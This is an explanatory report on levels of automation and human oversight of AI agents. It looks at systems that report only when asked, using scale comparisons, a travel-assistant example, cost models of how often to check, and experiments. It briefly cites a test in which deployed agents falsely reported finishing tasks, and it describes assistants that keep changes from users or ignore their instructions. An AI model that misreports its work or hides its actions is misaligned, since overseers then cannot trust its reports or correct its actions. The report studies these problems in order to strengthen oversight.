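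| Scale | Number of levels | Basis | Does reporting help to define a level? | Where the system would fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley and Kaber | 10 | Who monitors, generates options, selects and implements | No, but sharing in the monitoring separates level 9 from level 10 | Level 9 if someone has the job of checking, otherwise level 10 |
| PACT (Taylor and colleagues) | 6 | The computer's autonomy and the pilot's authority | Yes, at every level | Level 5 is the closest, with failure warnings and the power to interrupt |
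| SMART (Proud and colleagues) | 8 for each of 4 functions | Who observes, orients, decides and acts | Yes, for every function | Between levels 6 and 7 for acting |
| SAE J3016 | 6 | Driving tasks, fallback and environment | Not reporting of past actions | No fixed place |
| Simmler and Frischknecht | 5, plus 5 for technical autonomy | Who decides, and whether the human can intervene or is informed | Yes, it separates level 4 from level 5 | Between levels 4 and 5, or level 5 on a literal reading |
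| Feng and colleagues | 5 | The user's role | No, logs are only an example at level 5 | Level 5 if the user has no role except to observe |
| Cihon and colleagues | 3 for each of 5 attributes | Impact and oversight | Yes, as a separate attribute | Middle grade for observability |

None of the seven scales clearly makes reporting on request its top level. PACT comes closest in wording, and Feng and colleagues' observer level comes closest in practice. On the scales that use reporting to distinguish their highest levels, the machine at the top level usually tells the human nothing.

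The same level number can mean different things on different scales. At level 8 of Endsley and Kaber's scale, for example, the human still helps to generate the options.

### Asking for advice and asking for a report

At level 1 of PACT, near the bottom of the scale, "only if requested" refers to advice the pilot asks for before acting. The similar phrase "only if asked" appears near the top of the ten-level scale, at level 8, where it refers to a report the person asks for after the computer has acted.

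Suppose a pilot is deciding whether to release chaff. At PACT's level 1, the pilot can ask the computer for a recommendation. If the pilot doesn't ask, the computer does nothing, and the pilot still makes the decision and knows what it was. At level 8 of the ten-level scale, the computer has already released the chaff, and a pilot who doesn't ask may not know that it is gone. In PACT, information that comes before an action is called "feed-forward", and information that comes after it is called "feedback".

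Feng and colleagues similarly describe an AI agent at level 1, their lowest level, as a copilot that stays in the background and provides support on demand while the user does the planning. Describing a system as "on demand" therefore reveals little about its autonomy unless one also knows who acts if nobody makes a demand.

A person must notice that there is something to ask about before asking for advice, just as before asking for a report. Taylor and colleagues address spatial disorientation, a pilot's false sense of the aircraft's position, motion or attitude. They consider it most dangerous when the pilot is unaware of it.

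Taylor and colleagues proposed that the computer stop waiting for a request when the aircraft's behaviour suggested that the pilot was disoriented. It would raise the flight controls from level 1 to level 2, where it gives advice unprompted, and might then tell the pilot to check the aircraft's attitude or pull up. They worked through the idea on a storyboard of a mission, which showed how the switch could work but did not test whether it would save a disoriented pilot. A computer that normally reports only when asked could likewise report unprompted when it detects that the person has missed something.

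### How consistently people can score reporting

Placing a system on any of these scales requires someone to judge what its users can find out. Cihon and colleagues tested how consistently people make that judgement. Three researchers read the code of the ten AutoGen applications and scored all five attributes. The study measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

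κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means the raters always agreed, and 0 means they agreed no more often than they would by chance. The overall kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues describe as substantial agreement. Kappa was 0.67 for the organisation of agents, 0.65 for consulting a human and 0.60 for the environment, but only 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions.

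A kappa of 0.47 means the raters achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. After discussion, they placed five applications in the dashboard grade and five in the logs grade. If their individual scores had the same even split, two raters would agree half of the time by chance, and this kappa would mean they actually agreed a little under three-quarters of the time.

The raters had difficulty distinguishing logs that may be useful to developers from information that makes users meaningfully aware of what the agent is doing. To score observability, they searched the code for terms such as "log" and "display". This can reveal that an application keeps a record, but not whether a user knows where the record is or understands it. The low figure suggests that an assessor can't determine whether a system "informs only if asked" from the code alone. The assessor also has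 to specify who is asking and what would count as an answer.

The exact figure is uncertain because there were only ten applications and three raters. The raters agreed even less about which actions an agent could take than about reporting. Those actions are difficult to identify from the code because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks.

Feng and colleagues object more generally that inspecting code doesn't capture how users and agents interact. A direct test of reporting would be to let an agent work for an hour, then ask an ordinary user to find out what it did.

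## Why reporting only on request counts as high autonomy

The ten-level scale ranks a computer that reports only when asked (level 8) above one that always reports (level 7), although both may do exactly the same work. That order makes sense only if autonomy covers more than the work. The upper half of the scale combines the answers to three questions:

- Who chooses the action?
- Can a person stop it beforehand?
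- Who starts the communication afterwards?

The elementary functions in the 1978 table separated these questions, but a single number combines them. Moving up one level may therefore reduce a person's control at one point on the scale and only the information they receive at another.

### One trip at levels 5 to 10

Suppose a traveller has booked a 10 a.m. flight to Madrid for a 3 p.m. meeting next week. The airline moves the flight to 2 p.m., which is too late. An AI assistant with access to the traveller's calendar and payment card finds a seat on another airline at 8 a.m. for an extra £90. The new airline gives a full refund to anyone who cancels within 24 hours. The assistant doesn't know that the traveller and a colleague had planned to use the original flight to prepare for the meeting.

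| Level | What the assistant does | What the traveller loses compared with the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Proposes the switch and makes it if the traveller approves | A last look at the details while making the booking |
| 6 | Announces the switch and makes it after 30 minutes unless the traveller objects | The safety of doing nothing |
| 7 | Makes the switch, then always sends a message | The chance to stop it beforehand |
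| 8 | Makes the switch and mentions it only if the traveller asks | The prompt to look |
| 9 | Makes the switch and mentions it only if its own rules call for that | The certainty of an answer |
| 10 | Does whatever it decides about the trip, ignoring the traveller | Any influence over the trip |

The assistant picks the flight at all six levels, although at level 5 its choice has no effect without the traveller's consent. The traveller's control before the booking weakens at level 6 and disappears at level 7. A traveller who is driving when the level 6 announcement arrives may miss the 30 minutes allowed to object, and at level 7 the assistant books without waiting. But it still sends a message afterwards at level 7, so the traveller can remember the colleague and cancel the new ticket the same day.

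At level 8, the traveller could find the new booking by opening the trip history, but might not learn of it until the colleague asks about their plans for the flight. By then the refund period may have ended. At level 9, the assistant might have a rule to report only changes that cost more than £100. It would not report the £90 switch, and might not answer even a direct question about it. At level 10, an instruction to leave the trip alone would have no effect.

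### Final authority ends at level 6

Under the principle of human-centred automation, a human operator must remain the final authority over the automation. Inagaki puts the limit between levels 5 and 6, because from level 6 up the computer can act without the operator's agreement.

The person has already lost final authority at level 6, so that loss can't be why level 8 ranks above level 7.

Inagaki thinks that the computer should sometimes have the final authority. One of the chapter's examples is an engine failure during take-off. The rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and to continue otherwise. Pilots have only a second or two to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and begin to stop. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Inagaki modelled the expected loss from wrong and late decisions and proved that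 neither the pilot nor the computer should always be in charge. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer when it is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

A person's inability to decide in time is a good reason to let a computer act without permission, but it doesn't justify reporting only on request. Pilots whose aircraft has just abandoned a take-off need to know immediately that the computer did it and why, and telling them afterwards doesn't slow the decision. A designer who goes from level 5 to level 7 for speed needs another reason to go on to level 8.

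### Knowing that there is something to ask

At level 8, the person must know that there is something to ask about. If the assistant always reports and its messages get through, a traveller who has heard nothing can conclude that the booking is unchanged. At level 8, the same traveller may have the old flight, a new flight or no flight, and must ask regularly or wait for a clue from elsewhere to find out.

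The same problem can arise between people. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes a commuter aircraft that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The captain had rarely answered the first officer's calls even when he was well, so his silence did not alert the first officer that something was wrong.

Norman also describes a flight on which fuel leaked from one wing while the autopilot kept the aircraft level by slowly turning the control wheel. Any of the three crew members could have seen the wheel turn, but neither pilot noticed until the second officer pointed out an odd fuel gauge reading. When the crew switched the autopilot off, the aircraft began to roll because it was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The autopilot wasn't built to answer questions, but it resembled a level 8 system because the information was available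 to anyone who looked, and nothing prompted the crew to look.

Norman then imagines that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct the aircraft more and more, and the crew would almost certainly have found the problem much earlier. Both arrangements automate the flying for the captain, but only the first officer is likely to volunteer an observation. Norman concludes that the fault lay in poor feedback, not in too much automation. The thought experiment assumes a talkative crew, but not all crews are talkative, as the Cape Cod crash shows.

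### Four conditions for oversight on request

A person can oversee a level 8 system by asking only if four conditions hold:

1. The person has a reason to ask.
2. The person asks in time.
3. The answer is true and complete.
4. The person can still undo or correct the result.

Because all four conditions must hold, the chance that the person corrects a mistake can be poor even when each condition is fairly likely to hold. Suppose each condition holds in 90% of the cases in which the earlier ones hold. The person would then correct 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the mistakes. If the system reported every action promptly and the person read every report, only the last two conditions would be in doubt, and the person would correct 0.9², or 81%.

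A person who is wrong about what a system is doing may feel no need to check. Inagaki gives the example of a car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Another car cuts in between them, and the driver assumes that the system has detected it and will slow down. The system is still following the original vehicle, but the driver sees no reason to ask what it is doing and doesn't brake.

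Sometimes no single action would prompt a person to ask questions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that manages the correspondence of a research-group leader. It has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full slot. Over a week, however, it turns away a disproportionate number of students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader would object to this pattern but could find nothing wrong with any one refusal.

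A report given only on request is useful only if the person asks in time. The traveller has 24 hours to get a refund, whereas the driver has perhaps a second or two to act. People may also find it hardest to ask when they most need the report. Inagaki quotes William Rouse, a researcher who argued that people who badly need a computer's help probably have little capacity left for dealing with the computer. Rouse used this argument to support aids that start by themselves, but it applies equally to reports. An operator handling several problems at once is unlikely to open a log to see whether the automation has caused another.

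An agent's answer may not be true or complete. Baum and colleagues cite a live test in which some deployed agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed that they hadn't. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, therefore call an agent's work verifiable only if people can check its success, compliance with policy and important side effects against evidence outside the model's own account. For the trip, that means checking the airline's record of the booking as well as asking the assistant.

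A true answer can still leave out something important, such as a refund deadline at noon. Too much detail can be just as unhelpful, and Baum and colleagues reject a system that produces a million justifications in a form no human can read.

**Oversight depends on whether the person can undo or correct the result.** Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) discusses flash crashes, in which high-speed trading algorithms caused losses of billions of dollars in a few minutes. Market managers can often repair such damage if they have adequate logs of the trades. In aviation, medicine and other life-critical work, the consequences may be irreversible, and then even a perfect log only helps prevent the next mistake. A stop button doesn't replace the ability to undo an action, since it can't bring back a payment that has already gone out. Zhu and Cai warn more generally against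 treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

### Are the levels in the right order?

Johnson and colleagues object that the word "level" implies an order from less to more, which the ten descriptions may not have. For example, it is unclear who holds the power when the computer can filter the options and the person has no other way to find out what they are, even though selecting an option seems to involve more autonomy than collecting the options. A travel assistant that hides all but three flights may influence the outcome more than one that picks from a list the traveller can see.

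Johnson and colleagues also ask whether starting an action ranks above telling someone about it. They conclude that it probably depends on how critical the action is and how important the information is.

Their distinction between self-sufficiency and self-directedness makes the step from level 7 to level 8 look even stranger. The assistant is equally self-sufficient at both levels, because it needs the same amount of help with the booking. The traveller can also give it the same instructions at both levels. In practice, though, the assistant is more self-directed at level 8, because a traveller who doesn't know about the new flight won't tell it to cancel the booking.

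The trip example also shows that a higher level of automation can leave the traveller with more real control. At level 6, an assistant might allow ten seconds for a veto before buying a non-refundable ticket. At level 7, it might buy a refundable ticket and report at once, so the traveller could still cancel it for a refund.

Level 9 ranks above level 8 because the computer controls the communication, but the person doesn't always know less at level 9. A level 9 assistant with a rule to report every change of departure time would keep a traveller who never asks better informed than a level 8 assistant would.

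The order of levels 7 and 8 is more defensible. If the two systems are otherwise alike, including in how well they answer questions, the person at level 7 can get the same answers as the person at level 8 and also receives reports without asking. Reading the reports takes attention, but automatic reporting leaves the person at least as well informed, unless so many reports arrive that the person stops reading them.

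Zhu and Cai think that any single scale of autonomy hides the variables that matter most for usefulness and risk. They rate systems separately on delegated authority (which changes a system may make and who must authorise them), temporal persistence (whether its goals, memory and permissions last) and environmental coupling (how directly its actions affect the world). An assistant that reserves a seat once, without paying, would be low on all three. One that watches every trip for a year and buys tickets with a stored card would be much higher. Both could report only when asked, and so be rated level 8, but failing to ask the second one would be more dangerous.

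These objections are about what a level means, whereas Jamieson and Skraaning doubt the data used to predict how well people will perform at each level.

### High automation with high human control

Shneiderman objects that the ten-level list makes people think more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman instead proposes a chart with automation on one axis and human control on the other, which makes room for systems that are high on both. Airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers have high automation and low human control, because nobody has time to intervene. Playing the piano and riding a bicycle involve low automation and high human control, because people want to master them. Mousetraps and landmines are low on both. For complex and poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman recommends high automation with high human control.

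A level 8 travel assistant could fit that description. The traveller might set a maximum price, rule out certain airlines, search a clear history of changes and reverse any of them with one tap, even if the assistant never sends a message. So Shneiderman is right that a computer doing the whole task doesn't necessarily mean the person lacks control.

The two-dimensional chart has no fixed place for reporting, however. A designer could rate human control of the assistant as "high" because it has many settings, even if most travellers never opened the history. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is MCAS, an automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX that its designers believed could not fail. The user manual didn't describe it, and pilots weren't trained to switch to manual override. People can't ask about a system they don't know exists, so control that depends on asking doesn't help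 them.

Johnson and colleagues, like Shneiderman, reject a single scale, but they disagree with him about what should replace it. Johnson and colleagues want machines to be better team players. They observe that very good teams differ from good ones in the optional help their members give each other, such as saying "I'm running late" or pointing out that it has started to rain. A computer at level 8 offers none of this unless somebody asks. Shneiderman rejects computers as teammates and prefers powerful tools under human control, supported by audit trails and displays full of information.

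The travel assistant could either send an unprompted message that mentions the new flight or show the flight on a screen where the traveller can't miss it. Either would do more than level 8 requires. A screen works well for someone already looking at it, as a control room operator usually is. The traveller may not open the assistant for days, so the argument for a message is stronger here.

### Protecting attention and demanding answers

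The best argument for level 8 is that reports take time to read. The research-group leader's agent handles dozens of items an hour, and a message about each would hand much of the work back to the leader. Norman wanted more feedback but also warned against overusing alarms. Many instruments sounded a buzzer or flashed a message whenever a reading crossed a single threshold, and these alarms caused great difficulty because they were numerous and unreliable. According to Inagaki, one lesson of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident was that it may be better to suppress some alarms in certain circumstances.

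Higher levels can reduce workload in other ways too. Inagaki reports a computer simulation of an emergency at a nuclear plant, a ruptured steam generator tube, with automation at levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to complete the sequence of tasks, and level 7 gave the lowest mental workload. But at level 7, one level below on-request reporting, the computer still informs the operator, so the simulation doesn't show that reporting only on request would have reduced the workload further.

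Systems do need to protect people's attention, but that is a better reason to send fewer or better reports than to send none. The travel assistant, for example, could send one summary each evening. Level 8 also takes attention, because the person has to remember to ask and make the effort to check. It suits people who would look at the record anyway, such as an accountant who reconciles every payment at the end of the month.

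Norman wanted continual, natural feedback, like the informal talk of an experienced crew, but admitted in 1989 that nobody yet knew how to provide it. Current AI models can easily write "I moved your flight, and you are no longer travelling with your colleague" if they have the facts. Deciding which changes to report is harder, and a computer that makes that decision itself has moved to level 9.

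Level 8 has an advantage over levels 9 and 10 because the computer must reply when someone asks, but replying does not make it responsible for what happened. Baum and colleagues assign responsibility to people, including the "principal" who delegates work to an agent. In their view, the principal owes an explanation for any harm that their role required them to guard against, even if they were not at fault. They call this strict moral answerability and distinguish it from blame, which the principal may avoid with a good justification or excuse.

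If the agent cuts a student off from supervision, the student can demand an explanation from the research-group leader. The leader owes one even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed the student's request. At level 8 the agent reports only when asked, so a leader who never asks is answerable for refusals they don't know about.

### Setting limits before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues argue that much of the oversight of AI agents should happen before they act. Approving every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing broad patterns afterwards may come too late to prevent harm. They use Sheridan's division of a supervisor's job into planning, teaching the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the results. Monitoring is the hardest to do well over time, so they would shift much of the effort to planning and teaching beforehand and learning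 afterwards.

In their proposal, the principal writes a "normative agenda", which has four kinds of content. For the travel assistant it might look like this:

- **Purposes:** get the traveller to Madrid by 2 p.m.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** spend no more than £150 extra, and never book an overnight flight.
- **Considerations:** keep the traveller on the same flight as colleagues where possible.
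- **Escalation triggers:** ask the traveller if no flight meets these terms.

Training can make the agent responsive to the agenda, and technical barriers can enforce some of its terms. For example, a payment card with a £150 limit would block a more expensive booking even if the assistant tried to make it. Afterwards, the traveller reviews what the assistant did and revises the agenda for next time.

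This approach makes a high level of automation a less reliable sign of poor oversight. The traveller may be safer with an assistant that has a £150 limit and reports only when asked than with one that reports everything but has no limit. The escalation triggers also require approval for difficult cases, so the same assistant works at level 5 for some trips and level 8 for others.

Regular inspections also help with the first of the four conditions, because the traveller looks at the record on a set day without first having to suspect a problem. They help less with the other three. A weekly inspection would usually come after the 24-hour refund period had ended, and it would be no more reliable than the record itself.

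The agenda can also leave things out. The traveller might not have thought to mention colleagues until the assistant separated them. Baum and colleagues expect such gaps and rely on repeated inspection and revision to close them, which demands a lot from a busy person. They acknowledge that the documents and logs could become "oversight theatre", in which an organisation follows the procedures without changing what the agent does. They also leave open whether current systems can meet their technical requirements, which include records that a person can inspect and an agenda that can hold and transmit changes. If high-risk agents can't meet these requirements, they would postpone deployment rather than weaken them.

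## Mathematical models of when a supervisor should ask

At level 8 of the ten-level scale, where the system reports only when asked, the supervisor has to decide how often to ask. Asking every minute may save no effort over doing the job by hand, but a supervisor who asks once a year will find most faults too late. Engineers were already calculating how often to check by the 1950s, though they first studied people who watched dials.

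### Watching dials

Senders (1964), in *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller of Multidegree of Freedom*, started from the fact that a person can look at only one place at a time. Someone in charge of several instruments must check them in turn, and cannot watch the others while looking at one.

How often a supervisor must check an instrument depends on how fast its reading changes. A standard result in signal theory is that reconstructing a signal whose fastest component completes *w* cycles a second requires at least 2*w* evenly spaced samples a second. A supervisor therefore needs to look about once a second at a needle with a top frequency of 0.48 cycles a second, but only once every 17 seconds at one with a top frequency of 0.03.

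*An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) tested this rule with six dials. Participants pressed a switch whenever a needle passed a limit, while a camera filmed their eyes at 12 frames a second. Faster dials got more looks, but the differences were smaller than the rule predicted. In the main analysis, which covered three people, they looked at the slowest dial about every 4.5 seconds, almost four times as often as the rule required, and at the fastest about 0.82 times a second, when the rule predicted 0.96.

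Forgetting may explain some of the extra looks at slow dials. After several seconds spent on other needles, a person is unsure both where the slow needle was and where it is now. A supervisor who asks a computer for a report has the same problem if nobody keeps the previous report.

An equipment fault produced the result closest to level 8. One participant's fastest dial was dead throughout the recording. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 in the second and 5 in the fourth, and had stopped looking by the tenth. This was one person in an unplanned test, and ignoring a dead dial is sensible. But if the needle had started to move in the eleventh minute, she would probably have been slow to notice. A supervisor may likewise stop asking a computer that gives the same uneventful answer every time.

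The signal-theory rule suits someone who has to know a reading at every moment, but most people who watch instruments only want to know whether a reading is within acceptable limits. Senders and colleagues reasoned that such a person should look again once the probability that the reading has crossed a limit exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how much attention a look takes and how much harm a missed crossing would do. A slowly changing reading close to its limit may therefore deserve more attention than a fast-changing one that stays far from its limit.

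Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969), in *Human Visual Sampling Processes*, used a flight simulator and three pilots to compare the signal-theory rule with an economic model by Carbonell. In Carbonell's model, the instruments form a queue to be read, and the risk of leaving each one unread grows with time.

### Sheridan's sampling model

In 1970 Sheridan worked out how long a supervisor should wait between samples of a process. The supervisor resets the controls after each sample, using the best information available, and leaves them alone until the next one. A longer wait means fewer samples, but the settings become less suitable as the process changes.

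Sheridan used Bayesian preposterior analysis, which puts a value on a sample before anyone takes it. The supervisor works out the best control setting for each reading the sample might give, then averages the expected results, weighted by the probability of each reading. The sample's value is the expected improvement over acting without it, which the supervisor compares with its cost. Repeating the calculation for different waits shows which wait gives the best return.

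By this reasoning, a sample is worth nothing if the supervisor would choose the same setting whatever it showed. The same applies to questions at level 8, so a traveller who would keep any flight the assistant booked gains nothing practical by asking about it.

Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, compared people's sampling with the optimal strategy. Participants predicted a randomly fluctuating signal and chose when to sample it. Their score combined the average penalty for sampling with the mean squared difference between the signal and their control setting, so a large error counted for much more than a small one. Participants departed from the optimal strategy in several consistent ways, including a tendency to avoid long intervals between samples even when these were best.

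More recent evidence is consistent with this. In *Costly information sampling* (2019), people paid for information in a pointing task that could earn them a reward. They adjusted correctly to changes in cost, but almost all of them bought more information than was optimal.

These results seem to contradict the worry that supervisors of a level 8 system will ask too rarely, but the tasks were very different from overseeing a reliable computer. Sampling was a central part of the job, and in Sheridan and Rouse's experiment the signal kept changing, so a new reading usually contained new information. A supervisor of a level 8 system has other work to do and will usually learn from asking that nothing is wrong.

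### A simple model of regular checks

A simplified model with invented numbers shows how the costs trade off. Suppose a company uses an AI agent that processes orders and reports only when asked. The model needs four quantities:

- *r* is the number of faults that arise per hour.
- *c* is the cost of each check.
- *d* is the cost per hour of a fault that nobody has noticed.
- *T* is the number of hours between checks.

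The supervisor makes 1/*T* checks an hour, which cost *c*/*T*. Faults can begin at any point between two checks, so on average a fault runs for half the interval, *T*/2 hours, and costs *dT*/2. Since *r* faults arise each hour, they cost *rdT*/2 an hour. The total is about:

hourly cost = *c*/*T* + *rdT*/2

Lengthening the interval reduces the first term and increases the second. To find the minimum, one sets the derivative with respect to *T* to zero:

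−*c*/*T*² + *rd*/2 = 0, so the best *T* = √(2*c*/(*rd*))

At this interval the two terms are equal, and the hourly cost is √(2*crd*).

If a check costs $5, one fault arises every 100 hours (*r* = 0.01), and an unnoticed fault costs $100 an hour (*d* = 100), the best interval between checks is √10, or about 3.16 hours, and the cost is about $3.16 an hour. The two figures match only because *rd* = 1.

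| Hours between checks | Cost of checking per hour | Cost of unnoticed faults per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $5.50 |
| 3.2 | $1.58 | $1.58 | $3.16 |
| 8 | $0.63 | $4.00 | $4.63 |
| 24 | $0.21 | $12.00 | $12.21 |

The supervisor doesn't have to ask at exactly the interval that minimizes cost, because any interval between two and five hours costs no more than $3.50 an hour, about 11% above the minimum.

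A large misjudgement is much more expensive. Suppose the supervisor grows complacent after months without trouble and believes faults are a hundred times rarer than they are. The formula would then give a check every 32 hours, and the real cost would be about $16 an hour, five times the minimum.

The formula also implies a limit on how many systems one person can oversee. If the $5 pays for six minutes of the supervisor's time, checking 31 such agents would take 186 of every 190 minutes, so some checks would have to wait for others. In 1966, Senders and colleagues described attention as this kind of queue, in which a person is more likely to miss something because two instruments may need a look at once.

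### Comparing checks with automatic reports

Suppose the agent instead reports every action, as at level 7. It sends 20 notices an hour, and each takes $0.50 of the supervisor's time to read, so automatic reporting costs $10 an hour. If every notice about a fault reveals it immediately, unnoticed faults add no cost. With these numbers, reporting only on request is cheaper, at $3.16 an hour.

With *c* and *r* unchanged, automatic reporting becomes cheaper than checking when unnoticed faults do more than $1,000 of damage an hour (*d*), even if the supervisor checks at the best interval. Checking at that interval costs √(0.1*d*) an hour, which reaches $10 when *d* is $1,000. The supervisor should then check every hour, spending $5 on checks and losing $5 to faults.

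A designer can also reverse the order by having the system send fewer notices. At $0.50 each, six notices an hour cost $3, slightly less than the best schedule of checks costs even when *d* is only $100. This works only if the six notices still reveal every fault. Whether level 8 saves attention therefore depends heavily on how many notices the alternative would send.

### Deadlines and irreversible harm

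Damage sometimes begins at a deadline instead of building up by the hour. The travel assistant's mistaken booking costs nothing if the traveller cancels within 24 hours and may cost the whole fare after that. Checking more than once a day would bring no extra benefit, while checking less often would let some mistakes pass the deadline. With *c* at $5 and *r* at 0.01, checking every 24 hours is worthwhile if an uncancelled mistake costs more than about $21. If it costs less, the cheapest policy is never to check. Checking regularly but less than once a day is not the best choice in either case.

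Some harm is immediate and irreversible, as when an agent sends a payment that nobody can recover. If each fault costs a fixed amount *D* the moment it occurs, the hourly cost is:

hourly cost = *c*/*T* + *rD*

The second term no longer contains *T*, so checking more often doesn't reduce the harm. If *D* is $20,000, the company loses an average of $200 an hour whether the supervisor checks every minute or never. Automatic reporting doesn't help either, because the notice arrives after the payment has gone out. A check or a notice can't recover the first loss, but it might help the supervisor prevent another.

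If approving an action takes as long as reading a notice, 20 approvals an hour cost $10. They could save the full $200 if the supervisor recognises every bad payment beforehand. A spending limit might save much of the money without taking any of the supervisor's attention. For irreversible actions, then, the choice between levels 7 and 8 matters much less than whether anything can stop the action before it takes effect.

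### What the simple model leaves out

The most important assumption is that every check or notice reveals the fault at once. If each check has only an even chance of revealing an existing fault, the average fault lasts one and a half intervals instead of half an interval. The supervisor should then check every 1.8 hours, and the cost rises from $3.16 to $5.48 an hour. If the agent's record omits the fault, more frequent checks add expense without revealing it.

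Automatic reporting depends on the same assumption. People sometimes miss faults shown on a display, and a supervisor who overlooks the one notice about a fault may not get another. If the supervisor overlooks half of these notices, and each overlooked fault runs for ten hours before something else exposes it, automatic reporting costs $15 an hour instead of $10. When attention is imperfect, either arrangement can therefore cost less, depending on whether people are more likely to miss a fault during a deliberate check or in a stream of notices.

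The model also simplifies by assuming that faults arise independently at a steady rate, that each causes damage at a constant rate, and that the supervisor can fix a fault as soon as it comes to light. It further assumes that the supervisor knows *r* and *d* and keeps to the schedule. In practice *r* may be the hardest to estimate, because a supervisor who seldom checks learns little about how often the system fails. Of the four conditions for oversight on request, the schedule provides a reason to ask and the formula sets the timing, but the model assumes that the answer is true and that a remedy is possible.

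The model also treats a check that finds no fault as wasted. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reports on a workshop of nine experts who thought a human supervisor must always be able to set new subgoals. A check on the order agent might reveal no fault but still persuade the supervisor to change the agent's goals. The workshop concluded that no single or simple model of supervisory control was appropriate at the time.

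### Two models that favour more computer authority

The harm that waiting could cause can also determine who should make a decision. This is why, in Inagaki's analysis of an engine failure during take-off, authority passes from the pilot to the computer as the aircraft approaches V1.

When the alert sounds, the pilot may believe it, disbelieve it or hesitate. For each arrangement, the expected loss is the probability of each wrong or late decision multiplied by the loss it would cause, summed over all such decisions. A moment's hesitation does relatively little harm far below V1, where plenty of runway remains and the pilot may recognise a false alert, but close to V1 it can carry the aircraft past the last point at which it should try to stop.

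Inagaki also examined whether better information could keep the pilot in charge at every speed. The standard alert reads "Engine failure", which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it at a critical moment. The analysis showed that for the pilot to keep authority throughout, the display must instead show "Go" or "Abort". In a later experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, however, decisions were less accurate with an improved display than when authority shifted between pilot and computer. Even a prompt and well-worded message may therefore not work as well as letting the computer act.

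The second model, by Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki, simulates a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear plant. The emergency procedure has seven steps, each with several substeps. They analysed a substep in which the operator and the automation must shut off the coolant flow in one pipe by sending a command to close a valve, moving the valve and checking its state.

The researchers modeled the work as a network of tasks, each assigned to the human or the automation, and built versions for levels 5, 6 and 7. They simulated the networks many times with random variation and with different assumptions about how reliable the operator and the automation were. The simulation estimated workload from moment to moment, assuming that two tasks interfere more when they use the same mental resources, as two verbal tasks do.

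Level 6 was the fastest, and level 7 gave the lightest mental workload. Level 6 might therefore suit a plant that needs the valve closed quickly, and level 7 might suit one whose operators are already overloaded. Inagaki lists several possible measures of workload, including its peak, its average and the time above a threshold.

Requiring approval did not rank first on either measure, so the simulation supports giving the computer more authority than level 5 allows. However, the operators were also simulated, so the results are only as reliable as the assumptions about how long people take and how often they err.

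## Experiments on automation levels and on what automation reports

Experiments measure real people instead of relying on a model's assumptions about operators. Most experiments on levels of automation vary how much of a task the computer does. Others keep the computer's work the same and vary what people can see of it, which is closer to the difference between automatic reporting (level 7) and on-request reporting (level 8).

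### Taking over when automation fails

People who have only been watching automation often struggle to take over when it fails. Kaber and Endsley link this out-of-the-loop performance problem to four effects of giving up direct control: operators miss changes in the system, trust the computer too much, lose situation awareness and forget their manual skills.

Early results conflicted. According to a paper from MITRE, an American research organisation, some flight experiments in the 1970s suggested that people were better at noticing failures under automatic control than when flying by hand. But in five years of experiments at the University of Illinois, Kessel and Wickens consistently found that people noticed failures more slowly when a computer was in control.

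In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave students a navigation task and automated it to different degrees with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions. In the conditions where students had less situation awareness, they also took longer to decide once the expert system failed. Intermediate levels of automation, at which students kept some control, preserved awareness better than full automation did. Endsley and Kiris concluded that automation most likely reduced awareness by making the students passive. If so, sending people more reports may not fully restore their awareness, because reading about a decision is also passive.

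Kaber and Endsley compared all ten levels of their own scale, which is based on who does the work. Thirty students worked on a simulation in which boxes of different colours and sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy.

Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the computer handed control back three times, at random moments, for one minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked questions about what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

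No level was best at everything. Students dealt with the most boxes at two fairly low levels, Action Support and Batch Processing, where they made the plans and the computer helped carry them out or carried them out alone. They let the fewest boxes through at two higher levels, Rigid System and Automated Decision Making, where the computer generated the options or helped generate them.

After the computer handed back control, students recovered worst at Batch Processing and Automated Decision Making, although Batch Processing had been among the best levels while the automation worked. At both levels they had been lining up targets in advance, and Kaber and Endsley think this drew the students' attention away from the present.

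The results for situation awareness were the opposite of what the out-of-the-loop problem would predict. Students understood the state of the task better at levels where the computer selected the targets or helped select them, including Full Automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that automating these choices also lowered workload. Students with nothing to decide presumably had time to watch the boxes. A person using a level 8 system may spend that time on other work instead, and would then give the automated task no extra attention.

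The students could also notice the failures easily, because the computer gave them control. The experiment therefore measured how they recovered from failures more than how they discovered them. A person overseeing a level 8 system often has to discover the failure first.

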